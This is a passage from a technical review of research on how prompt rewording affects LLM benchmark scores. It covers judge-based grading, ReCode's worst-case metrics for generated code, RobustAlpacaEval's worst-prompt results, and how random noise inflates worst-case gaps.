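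*Flaw or Artifact?*, published in September 2025, is the strongest evidence that the choice of scoring method matters. It tested seven models: Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of its six benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three called for free-form answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). The researchers used 12 prompt templates, mostly written with GPT-4o, and greedy decoding throughout.

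They scored most of the answers twice, once with a traditional method and once with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each written answer with the reference. For multiple choice, the traditional method was the shortcut of taking the most probable option as the model's answer. For NarrativeQA it was word overlap, and for MATH it was the kind of symbolic check described above. SimpleQA had no traditional method, so only the judge scored its answers.

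The judge removed most of the variation between templates. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Gemma-2's standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The same happened with older models, so newer training doesn't explain it. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge.

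The ranking of models also became more stable, though the improvement was smaller than it looks from the headline figures. On GPQA Diamond, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.15 to 0.90, but the first figure covers the four downloadable models and the second covers all seven. A ranking is easier to keep stable when it includes models of very different ability. For the same four models, the correlation rose only to 0.50. On OpenbookQA it rose from 0.42 to 0.74, and on ARC-Challenge from 0.30 to 0.92.

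The templates also did not change the questions. For SimpleQA, all but one just added a sentence before the question, such as an invitation to "Channel your inner detective". Some of the MATH templates differed only in their worked examples. So the results concern changes to the text around a question, and rewording the question itself might hurt performance more.

The paper concludes that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed, and that scoring methods may explain more of the reported sensitivity than the models do. Human annotations by three students, covering 50 questions per benchmark, complicate this conclusion. The table shows how often the verdict was the same under every template.

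| Benchmark | Model that answered | Same verdict under all 12 templates | Share of variance due to the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 19% |

Overall, the verdict stayed the same on 73% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, almost half of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

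The last column gives the brittleness score from Brittlebench, calculated from the paper's figures. The researchers treated the 12 templates as 12 raters and reported Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all raters agree and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For right-or-wrong verdicts and *m* templates, the brittleness score is (1 − κ)(*m* − 1)/*m*. The scores are well below the figure of roughly one half that Brittlebench found for most downloadable models, although Brittlebench's edits were much harsher. This gives the paper's argument some support, but a fifth to a third of the variance is still too much to call an artifact.

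Some of the apparent changes may be grading errors, especially on NarrativeQA, where the students' agreement with each other was only moderately good (κ = 0.69). They agreed more closely on GPQA Diamond (κ = 0.91) and ARC-Challenge (κ = 0.99), so most of the changes on those benchmarks were probably real.

Here, as in GPT-4.1's results on GSM8K, the average hides changes in individual items. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved between templates, yet seven of the 50 questions that people checked got a different verdict under at least one of them. The gains and losses cancelled out. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with reworded questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA was only 2.3 points lower when they took its most common result across all versions of each question. But that result differed from the one for the original wording on 22% of questions, and 40% of questions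 got at least two different results. (The possible results were correct, incorrect and not attempted.)

A better scoring method fixes the measurement of averages. It doesn't make the model give the same user the right answer twice.

### Whether the judge is brittle too

If a judge replaces a rigid scoring rule, the judge's own sensitivity to wording becomes part of the test. JudgeSense measures this sensitivity for 25 judges on four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. In one pair of prompts for the first task, the statement stayed the same but the instruction changed from "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" to "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

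Even at a temperature of zero, a judge can give different verdicts to identical prompts. So each judge saw every item four times, twice with each instruction. Bellibatlu and colleagues then subtracted one rate of agreement from the other:

ΔJSS = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between identical prompts)

Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompts were identical and 79.2% of the time when they were reworded, a drop of about 20.6 percentage points. The table shows the average drop across judges.

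| Task | Judge's options | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | YES or NO | 5.7 points |
| Preference | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | A or B | 3.4 points |

Many of the judges come from the same few companies, so they may share weaknesses. When the researchers allowed for this, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important in practice.

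Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When a judge gives 3 and 4 nearly equal probability, a slight shift can change its rating, and most of the disagreements were by a single point. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. That doesn't prove that judges are more stable with only two options, because a two-way choice can hide the same underlying shift. A judge still answers YES when its probability of YES drops from high to just over half.

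Subtracting the noise can make an inconsistent model look robust. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points on coherence, but it agreed with itself on just 67% of *identical* prompts, so it had little consistency left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from any result where self-agreement was below 90%. The same problem arose when they ran Haiku through agent software that sent it items in batches. Its loss on coherence shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, but only because its self-agreement had fallen to 68%.

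A judge can also be consistent but wrong. On coherence, the most accurate judge matched the human rating 45% of the time, compared with 35% for always answering 4. The list of models also has gaps; for example, it includes none from OpenAI.

Subasic and colleagues found larger effects when they tested five judge models with five versions of each instruction. Agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.89 when they repeated identical prompts. Across wordings, it averaged 0.40 according to their table, though their text gives 0.24 without explaining the difference. Agreement was highest (0.69) when judges checked whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, and among the lowest (0.28) when they scored open-ended responses from 1 to 10. This is consistent with JudgeSense, where the rating scale was the least stable task.

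They also had people grade answers using the same reworded instructions, and reported a κ of 0.80. The comparison suggests people are much more consistent than the models, but the researchers "normalized" the human figures to run from 0 to 1 and don't say clearly whether they did the same for the models' figures. Pairs like "understandable" and "easy to comprehend" may account for some of the models' disagreement.

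None of this undermines the use of a judge in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where the judge made a yes-or-no decision using a reference answer, its instructions barely changed, and its verdicts closely matched the students' on every benchmark except NarrativeQA. Scoring a summary out of five without a reference is much riskier. A tester who has to do it should keep the judge's instructions fixed, ask it about specific facts where possible, and run a sample of identical prompts twice to measure how much its scores vary. These precautions matter most for a worst-case score, which a single mistaken rejection can lower.

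## Worst-case scores for generated code

To compute a worst-case score, every output must be judged reliably. For code, unit tests can do this by running each program on chosen inputs, however differently the programs are written. Wang and colleagues used such tests when they built ReCode in 2022, and later studies have used their measures.

### What ReCode edits

ReCode starts from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Each prompt gives the name of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the code. ReCode reports over 30 types of prompt edit and gives results for 28 of them, in four categories.

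| Part of the prompt | Types of edit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 10 | Typos, random capitals, synonyms, a change of tense, back-translation |
| Function name | 6 | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` or `finf_char_long` |
| Syntax | 6 | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, a variable gets a new name, code that never runs appears |
| Format | 6 | Extra blank lines, tabs instead of spaces, a long line split in two |

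The syntax and format edits can only be applied to code, so for these the researchers added the first half of the reference solution to the prompt. This makes the task easier. CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model they tested, solved 30.5% of the HumanEval problems from the description alone and 54.9% when the prompt also included half the solution.

The typo and synonym edits skipped any word in the description that also named a function, variable or type. This avoids the problem Romanou and colleagues encountered on HumanEval, where models copied the noise into their programs.

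Five programmers compared 150 edited prompts with the originals. For 90% of the pairs, most of the programmers said the meaning was exactly the same. They also rated how natural the prompts looked, from 0 to 1. The originals averaged 0.92. The edited versions averaged lower, at 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP, mainly because of typos and random capitals.

Not all of the edits that changed the meaning will lower a worst-case score, because a slight change often leaves the same program correct, and many prompts include worked examples that show what the user wants. But some of the edits are plainly bad. Synonym substitution turned a request for "words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" into one for words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

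### Robust Pass

The usual score for generated code is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, a tester samples *n* programs for a problem and counts the correct ones, *c*. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* programs out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these picks contain only failures. So for one problem

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

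and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Robust Pass uses the same formula with a stricter idea of success. The tester makes *s* edited versions of a prompt *x* and samples *n* programs for each version. The first program from every version goes into one group, the second program from every version into another, and so on. A group counts as correct only if all *s* programs in it pass. If rc_s(*x*) is the number of correct groups, then

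RP_s@*k* = E_x[1 − C(*n* − rc_s(*x*), *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

where E_x is the average over problems. Take one problem with three edited versions and four programs for each:

| Group | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Whole group correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| 4 | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |

One group is correct, so RP₃@1 is 1 − 3/4, or 25%. Accuracy under perturbation is 75%, because nine of the twelve programs pass.

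With two attempts, three of the six possible pairs of groups leave out the correct one, so RP₃@2 is 50%. A user with two tries would still always succeed, because each version has only one failing program and any two programs written for the same version therefore include a correct one. Robust Pass is lower because it requires a single group whose programs are all correct.

The grouping is also arbitrary. If the three failures had fallen in the same group, RP₃@1 would have been 75%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by using greedy decoding, which gives one program per version. RP_s@1 is then the share of problems that the model solves under all *s* edited prompts.

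### Robust Drop and Robust Relative

Robust Pass on its own doesn't show how much a model has lost, since a weak model scores badly with or without edits. Robust Drop divides the loss by the original score:

RD_s@*k* = (Pass@*k* − RP_s@*k*) / Pass@*k*

Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. Under greedy decoding, a problem is lost if the model solved the original prompt but fails at least one edited version. It is gained if the model failed the original but solves at least one edited version. For *N* problems,

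RR_s@1 = (problems lost + problems gained) / *N*

Five problems with three edited versions each are enough to show how the measures differ.

| Problem | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The original score is 80%. Accuracy under perturbation is 11 out of 15, or 73%, which is only slightly lower. Robust Pass is 40%, because the model solves only the first two problems under every edit, and Robust Drop is (80 − 40)/80, or 50%. Robust Relative is 60%, because edits made the model fail problems 3 and 4, which it had originally solved, and solve problem 5, which it had originally failed. Solving problem 5 doesn't change Robust Pass or Robust Drop, even though a user who chose the second wording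 would have received a working program.

For more than one attempt, the researchers define losses and gains within the *n* samples for each problem, writing rc⁻ and rc⁺ for the two counts:

RR_s@*k* = E_x[2 − C(*n* − rc⁻, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) − C(*n* − rc⁺, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)]

Robust Relative adds the chance that *k* samples include a loss to the chance that they include a gain. It rose with *k* in ReCode's experiments because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a change. Robust Drop stayed about the same because Pass@*k* and Robust Pass rose together.

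Robust Pass covers only the edited prompts, so it can be higher than the original score. Putting the descriptions in the future tense, for example, raised CodeGen-16B-mono's score from 30.5% to 31.1% on HumanEval, a Robust Drop of −2%. A low Robust Relative may just mean that a model fails nearly everything. GPT-J-6B had the lowest Robust Relative of the nine models for edited HumanEval descriptions, 11%, but it had solved only 12% of the original problems and its Robust Drop was 70%.

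### What CodeGen lost

The table shows the greedy results for CodeGen-16B-mono, with five versions of each random edit.

| Benchmark | Part edited | Original score | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58% | 35% |
| HumanEval | Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 30% | 20% |
| HumanEval | Syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 71% | 47% |
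| HumanEval | Format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 36% | 25% |
| MBPP | Description | 40.7% | 16.3% | 60% | 47% |
| MBPP | Function name | 40.7% | 27.9% | 31% | 25% |
| MBPP | Syntax | 57.1% | 3.8% | 93% | 67% |
| MBPP | Format | 57.1% | 40.3% | 29% | 25% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the first row means that the model solved 50 as published and 21 under every edit to the description. Robust Relative corresponds to 58 changed problems. The fall from 50 to 21 accounts for 29 of them, so the other 29 were probably gains, which the other two measures don't show. The split would differ if the model had failed some original prompts and then solved every edited version, but that is unlikely with so many versions. So of the 114 problems that CodeGen failed as published, it could solve about a quarter under some other version of the description.

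Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to syntax edits, which produced the sharpest drop, from 57.1% to 3.8% on MBPP. Nearly all of this drop comes from one type of edit, the insertion of dead code, meaning a loop that runs zero times or a condition that is never true. On MBPP, dead code alone lowered the score to 5.5%, while each of the other five syntax edits left it between 42.6% and 54.4%. On HumanEval, the score for dead code alone was 15.9%, the same as for all syntax edits together.

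In one failure, CodeGen had to complete a function that converts a number to another base. The half-written function broke off where the main calculation should go, and the edit had added a loop over an empty range at that point, with a `return` statement inside it. CodeGen wrote a blank line and stopped. This is a real weakness, because a good programmer would ignore the useless loop and finish the function. But few people would write such a loop, so the 93% drop is a poor guide to how the model would handle ordinary variation in code.

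Back-translation, the description edit closest to a user's rewording, lowered CodeGen's score much less, from 30.5% to 24.4% on HumanEval and from 40.7% to 38.7% on MBPP. Each prompt has only one back-translated version, so the losses and gains can be worked out exactly. On HumanEval, CodeGen failed 14 problems it had solved with the original prompts and solved four it had failed. On MBPP, it lost about 4% of the problems and gained about 2%.

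Random capitals and stray spaces each lowered the HumanEval score to 17.7%. The score fell far less under back-translation, but that edit had only one chance to break each solution, while the other two had five each.

### How many prompts the worst case covers

For a single type of random edit, RP₅@1 requires a model to get five edited prompts right. The category scores require success on every type of edit in the category, with five versions of each random type and one version of each type that always gives the same result. Seven of the ten description edits are random, so each problem has 7 × 5 + 3 = 38 edited prompts in that category. There are 26 for function-name edits and only ten for format edits.

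This explains why 12.8%, the HumanEval score for descriptions, is lower than the score for any single type of description edit. It also means that the tests for some categories in the table are stricter than for others. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing each edited prompt, it would pass all of them 82% of the time with ten prompts, but only 46% of the time with 38. The number of prompts alone could explain part of the gap between description and format edits.

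Adding another version can never raise a worst-case score, because a problem that has already failed stays failed. Suppose the model solves a randomly edited version of problem *x* with probability *p*_x, independently for each version. The expected score is then

RP_s@1 = E_x[(*p*_x)^s]

How fast the score falls as *s* grows depends on how a model's failures are spread across problems. One model might solve half of the problems under any wording and never solve the rest, much as Model A always failed the same tasks. It would score 50% at any *s*. Another model might solve any version of any problem 80% of the time. It would score 80% with one version, 51% with three, 33% with five and 11% with ten. The second model therefore scores higher than the first with up to three versions and lower with four or more. A Robust Pass at *s* = 5 can't be compared with one at *s* = 10, and even the ranking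 of two models may depend on the choice of *s*.

Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen-16B-mono with values of *s* from 1 to 10. Robust Drop grew with *s*, but at a slowing rate. The growth was particularly large for descriptions and syntax, where random edits can take many forms. They recommend *s* = 5 as a compromise, because the computation needed for testing rises in proportion to *s*.

The decoding method also affects the score. Robust Drop was about 40% when programs were sampled at a temperature of 0.2 with one version of each function-name edit, but 30% under greedy decoding with five versions. More versions can't make the test easier, so random failures probably counted as brittleness in the sampled runs.

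### Larger models solve more and change more

Increasing CodeGen-mono from 2 billion to 16 billion parameters raised the average Robust Pass from 0.174 to 0.217 and Robust Relative from 27.9% to 35.9%. The larger model was therefore better in the worst case, but its result changed on more problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be overfitting, relying on accidental features of the benchmark.

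A simpler explanation is that a model that solves more of the original problems has more of them to lose. Across each model's eight rows of results, Robust Drop averaged about 50% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger one, so both lost about the same share of the problems they had originally solved.

The results for the HumanEval descriptions are also evidence against overfitting. By the same calculation, the 2-billion-parameter model lost about 18 problems and gained about 16, while the larger model lost about 29 and gained about 29. The larger model thus had about 11 more losses and 13 more gains. A model that had overfitted to the published wording should do worse when the wording changes, not solve problems it had failed before.

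### Other languages and harder tests

In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) applied ReCode's method to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They tested six models, the newest being Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They also made the unit tests much harder to pass by accident, raising the average number per Java problem from 6.5 in the original benchmark to 748. For example, one Java function for listing the distinct elements of a list in order had passed all the original tests but gave the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers.

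The table shows two reported scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with edited descriptions. The strict score requires success on all five versions of an edit, and the looser one requires success on three of the five.

| Language | Original | All five versions | At least three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 55% | 27% | 47% |
| C++ | 57% | 38% | 53% |
| JavaScript | 60% | 35% | 53% |

Most of the loss disappears under the looser rule. In Java, for instance, it shrinks from 28 points to 8. So the model still solves most of these problems under most versions, and occasional failures lower the strict score.

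These figures measure something different from ReCode's. The 27% for Java is the average of the scores for the ten types of description edit, so Rabbi and colleagues appear to have averaged over types instead of requiring success on all of them. ReCode's rule would give at most 16%, because that was the model's score for synonym substitution alone. The difference is much larger for syntax edits. Magicoder-7B, another of the six models, has a category score of 57% in Java, but its score for dead code was only 4%, down from 86%. Newer small models still had the weakness that CodeGen showed in 2022.

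Chance also inflates some of the losses. Rewriting a function name in snake case gives the same result every time, so all five versions of that prompt are identical, yet Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's Java score fell from 55% to 32%. In ReCode, the same kind of renaming lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's score by about one point. Rabbi and colleagues describe their decoding as greedy, but they also give a temperature of 0.2 and note that outputs vary between runs. If the model was sampling, it had five chances to fail the same prompt, while the original score came from a single attempt.

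Larger models were not always more robust. With edited descriptions, the 6-billion-parameter version of CodeGen had a larger Robust Drop than the 2-billion-parameter version in Java (66% against 56%) but a smaller drop in C++ (50% against 57%).

### When a checker can pick the best answer

Worst-case scoring assumes that the user must accept the model's first answer. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that lets the model revise its code. The system translates programs from C to Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. A compiler checks that the Rust code is valid, and a fuzzer then runs both programs on many generated inputs to look for differences in behaviour. If a check fails, the system sends the error back to the model for another try.

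The researchers ran the system on 50 C files, 30 of them from car software that is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. They made 51 types of edit that don't change what the code does. GPT-4o mini performed well on nearly all of them. The clear exception was an edit in which a language model moved blocks of code into separate functions, which may have made the program's flow harder to follow.

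They then drew 10,000 random sets of 20 versions, with the unedited code in every set. For each file, they took the lowest, average and highest pass@5 in each set. The average was practically the same as for unedited code, but the lowest and highest results were far apart. Few edits did much harm overall, so different edits must have caused trouble for different files.

This worst case is less strict than ReCode's, because each version has its own five attempts and no single group of attempts has to succeed on every version. The best case is more useful here, because a system that can check its own output can try several versions of the input and keep whichever translation passes. Weiss and colleagues found that this could improve pass@5 by up to 9% over unedited code. CodeGen's 29 gained problems are further evidence that sensitivity to wording gives a system extra chances to find a solution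 when it has a reliable check.

The 9% probably overstates how much the edits themselves contribute. Choosing the best of 20 versions takes far more runs than translating the original five times, and the GPT models' results kept improving with more attempts at the unedited code. The fuzzer, like any set of tests, can also miss errors.

Feedback made a bigger difference than any of this. With unedited code, one round of error messages raised GPT-4o mini's pass@5 from 69% to 78%, and three more rounds added one percentage point.

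### Counting words until the code breaks

Robust Pass fixes the amount of editing and counts the problems that survive. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, turn this round and measure how much editing each problem can take. For a task description *t* and a model *M*, they define the distance to failure as

Δ(*t*, *M*) = min{‖*x*, *t*‖ : *M* fails on *x*}

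where *x* is a paraphrase and ‖*x*, *t*‖ is its distance from the original under some measure of text similarity. A model's robustness is the average of Δ over all tasks. They also record the last paraphrase that worked before the first failure, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts and the true limit may fall in the gap between the two.

To find Δ, a program replaces words with their neighbours in GloVe, a model that places words used in similar ways close together. It sorts the resulting paraphrases by distance and tries them in order until one produces code that behaves differently from the code generated from the original description. The search needed about 14 or 15 queries per task, fewer than the 38 prompts ReCode uses for descriptions alone.

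On 900 Java tasks, the first failure typically came after two or three words had changed. Models were more fragile on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. The paper dates from November 2026, but the models are much older: Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon.

The replacement words can also change the task, which is a serious problem. For the task "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character", the nearest neighbours of "character" include "protagonist" and "portrayed", and those of "write" include "read". Paul and colleagues deliberately kept words that don't fit the context, reasoning that users choose wrong words too. But a model asked to replace a "specified protagonist" has received a different request, or a nonsensical one. The finding that replacing two or three words can break the code therefore partly reflects how many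 replacements it takes to spoil the description.

When the search stops at the first failure, a low query count also can't establish that distance from the original prompt is what breaks the code. If every paraphrase had the same 7% chance of failing, however close it was to the original, the search would still end after about 14 paraphrases on average. Testing several paraphrases at each distance and reporting the share that fail would show whether failures become more common with distance.

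### Coding agents in 2026

Programmers now often use agents, which read through a project, edit several files and run tests. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested such agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of issues from software projects. It compared how many issues the agents resolved before and after changes that preserved the meaning.

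Agents resolved fewer issues in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. In the other three they resolved slightly more, but the increase was within the normal variation between runs. The models' ranking by issues resolved stayed the same in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth only two models, which had started 0.2 points apart, changed places. Their ranking by robustness was much less stable, so one can infer little about an agent's robustness to such changes from its position on an ordinary leaderboard.

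These are average scores, so they are closer to accuracy under perturbation than to Robust Pass and can hide changes on individual issues.

A strict worst-case score for agents would also need repeated runs of the unedited task. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), a study mainly about cost, repeated runs of the same task and prompt all succeeded or all failed in 81% to 97% of cases. In the other cases, some runs succeeded and others failed, and Robust Pass would count these cases as failures even though the prompt had not changed.

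## Worst-case scores for open-ended text, and the part chance plays

Unit tests can't grade an email or a piece of advice, so a worst-case score for open-ended writing needs a judge. Cao, Cai and colleagues computed such scores on RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark they built for *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024).

The researchers started from TinyAlpacaEval, a set of about 100 varied chatbot requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers reviewed and revised every paraphrase by hand to keep it fluent and faithful to the original. The rewordings were substantial, since turning one version of a request into another took about seven word changes for every ten words.

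GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's response was better, so a score of 50% means it rated the two equally good. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest, highest and average score across all 11 versions, then averaged each of these over the requests.

| Model | Original prompt | Average | Worst | Best | Standard deviation |
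|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2b | 16.32% | 15.27% | 4.42% | 36.60% | 11.78 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46% | 19.96% | 5.44% | 39.88% | 12.86 |
| Mistral-7b | 24.56% | 21.82% | 4.22% | 45.26% | 14.60 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.61% | 19.52% | 5.42% | 43.54% | 13.32 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.48% | 23.97% | 4.83% | 52.05% | 16.25 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 29.57% | 31.04% | 8.73% | 62.38% | 19.07 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.23% | 29.18% | 9.38% | 54.86% | 15.61 |

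Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18%. It scored 54.86% with the best wording of each request, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo, and 9.38% with the worst, a gap of 45.48 points. The larger Llama and Gemma models had higher averages than the smaller ones, but their scores also varied more with wording, perhaps partly because a model that averages 15% can fall at most 15 points below its average.

In one example, Llama-2-7b-chat had to decide from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam. With the original wording, it answered that the email was probably spam, and scored 0.9922. When the instruction was reworded to "examine the email topic to ascertain if it should be categorized as spam", it answered that the email did not appear to be spam, and scored 0.0005.

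### Three attempted remedies

Cao and colleagues tried three ways to raise the worst-case scores of the three Llama models. In one, self-refinement, the model rewrote each prompt to suit itself before answering. This lowered average scores by 10 to 14 points and worst-case scores to about 1%.

To make responses more consistent through distillation, the researchers collected paraphrases of 10,000 other requests and trained each model to answer one wording with the response it had given to another. The spread in scores shrank slightly for all three models, but so did the average score, and the worst-case score rose only for the 13-billion-parameter model, from 4.83% to 5.99%. The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to their own flawed outputs.

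The third method, voting, combines all the wordings while the model writes. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token under each of the 11 prompts, and the program averages them:

P(next token) = average over wordings *x* of P(next token | *x*, text so far)

All 11 wordings therefore lead to the same response. The worst-case score of Llama-2-70B-chat rose from 9.38% to 31.36%, which Cao and colleagues present as an effective improvement.

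Most of that gain comes from having only one response to score. If the program had picked one of the 11 ordinary responses at random and returned it for every wording, the worst-case score would have risen to the old average, 29.18%. Only the remaining 2.18 points could reflect better responses. By the same comparison, voting helped the 7-billion-parameter model by 2.83 points and hurt the 13-billion-parameter model by 6.71. Voting also multiplied the computation needed for each answer.

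### The worst prompt was hard to predict

A developer who could recognise a bad wording in advance could replace it. Cao and colleagues first checked whether the same wordings were bad for different models. The three Llama models shared a worst prompt for only 2% of requests, the two Gemma models for 13%, and all seven models for almost none. If each model's worst prompt were picked at random from the 11, three models would agree on about 0.8% of requests and two models on about 9%, so the real overlap was only a little above chance.

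The full rankings of the prompts agreed slightly more than chance too. Kendall's *W* was 0.238 for all seven models, 0.443 for the Llama models and 0.548 for the Gemma models. By the scale that Cao and colleagues cite, these values mean weak, moderate and strong agreement. But random rankings by *k* models give an average *W* of 1/*k*, which is 0.14 for seven models, 0.33 for three and 0.50 for two. The average rank correlation between pairs of models allows for this:

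average correlation = (*kW* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

It is 0.11 for all seven models, 0.16 for Llama and 0.10 for Gemma, so the agreement described as "strong" was the weakest of the three.

Information from the model itself did not help much in predicting which prompts would work better, either. Earlier research had found that prompts with lower perplexity, meaning text to which the model assigns a higher probability, tend to work better. But in the Llama models, the correlation between perplexity and score was positive about as often as negative, and below 0.3 in magnitude for about 45% of requests. A small network trained on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat picked the better of two prompts about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers also asked four models which of two prompts would help them respond better. Even when the choice was between the best and the worst prompt, the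 most successful model, Llama-2-70B-chat, was right only 59% of the time.

Cao and colleagues conclude that each model has its own weaknesses, which are very hard to foresee. Chance would produce much the same results. If it largely decides which of 11 responses scores lowest, different models will rarely share a worst prompt, and nothing about a prompt will predict whether it gets the lowest score.

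Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Over roughly 100 requests, a *W* of 0.238 is much too far above 0.14 to be chance, so something about the prompts affected all the models. The perplexity results also contain more strong correlations than noise should produce, since with 11 prompts about 63% of requests would have correlations below 0.3 by chance. The effect of wording appears to be real, but the benchmark can't show how large it is.

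### Why a minimum exaggerates sensitivity

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time however a question is worded. A tester who asks five versions and requires all five answers to be right will record a success rate of 0.9⁵, or 59%. That is a Robust Drop of 34%, even though wording has no effect. Sending the identical prompt five times would give the same drop.

The same thing happens with graded text. Suppose a model's summaries of the kettle review average 80 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 from run to run. If the tester tries 11 equally good prompts and the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between best and worst is about 3.2 standard deviations, so the best summary will score about 96 and the worst about 64.

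Run-to-run noise barely affects averages because high and low scores cancel out. With 100 requests, 11 wordings and one run of each, noise of 15 points adds about 0.45 points of uncertainty to the overall average. If the wordings were equally good, the same noise would lower the average worst-case score by about 24 points. Running more requests would make that score more precise but would not reduce this bias.

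The expected gap also depends on how many prompts the tester tries. Cao and colleagues recalculated the gap for Llama-2-70B-chat using every subset of its 11 prompts. The last column shows how the gap would grow for scores drawn from a normal distribution, scaled to match the result for two prompts.

| Prompts tested | Measured gap | Gap expected from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.33 | 16.33 |
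| 3 | 24.49 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 33.60 | 33.7 |
| 8 | 40.99 | 41.2 |
| 11 | 45.48 | 45.9 |

The match is close, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from wording or chance, because real differences between prompts would produce the same curve if they followed a normal distribution. The table does show that the 45.48-point gap depends partly on using 11 prompts. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough because the curve levels off, but the eleventh prompt still widened the gap by 1.3 points.

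### How much of the 45-point gap could be chance

The answer depends on how much the scores would have varied if the prompts had been identical. Cao and colleagues don't report this, and they give no temperature, decoding method, number of runs per prompt or error bars. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper among robustness tests that typically decode greedily and take one response per prompt, but Cao and colleagues may have done otherwise.

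The judge may also add noise. According to its documentation, AlpacaEval, the benchmark from which TinyAlpacaEval comes, randomises the order in which the judge sees the two responses, so that a judge that prefers the first response doesn't consistently favour one model. But if Cao and colleagues kept this setting, the order could also differ between two wordings of a request, and any preference the judge has for one position would then look like sensitivity to wording.

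The scores for Llama-2-70B-chat had a standard deviation of 15.61 points across the versions of a request. Variances from independent sources add up, so subtracting the variance due to noise from the total leaves the variance due to wording. The rough estimates below assume that the gap shrinks in proportion to the remaining standard deviation.

| Standard deviation for an identical prompt | Standard deviation due to wording | Gap due to wording |
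|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15.6 points | 45 points |
| 5 points | 14.8 points | 43 points |
| 10 points | 12.0 points | 35 points |
| 15 points | 4.3 points | 13 points |

Modest noise would barely change the 45-point gap between the best and worst of these 11 wordings, but noise of 15 points would account for most of it. On average, noise can only widen such a gap, so 45 points is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of the wording.

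### Randomness at temperature zero

Repeated runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, where they should be identical. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

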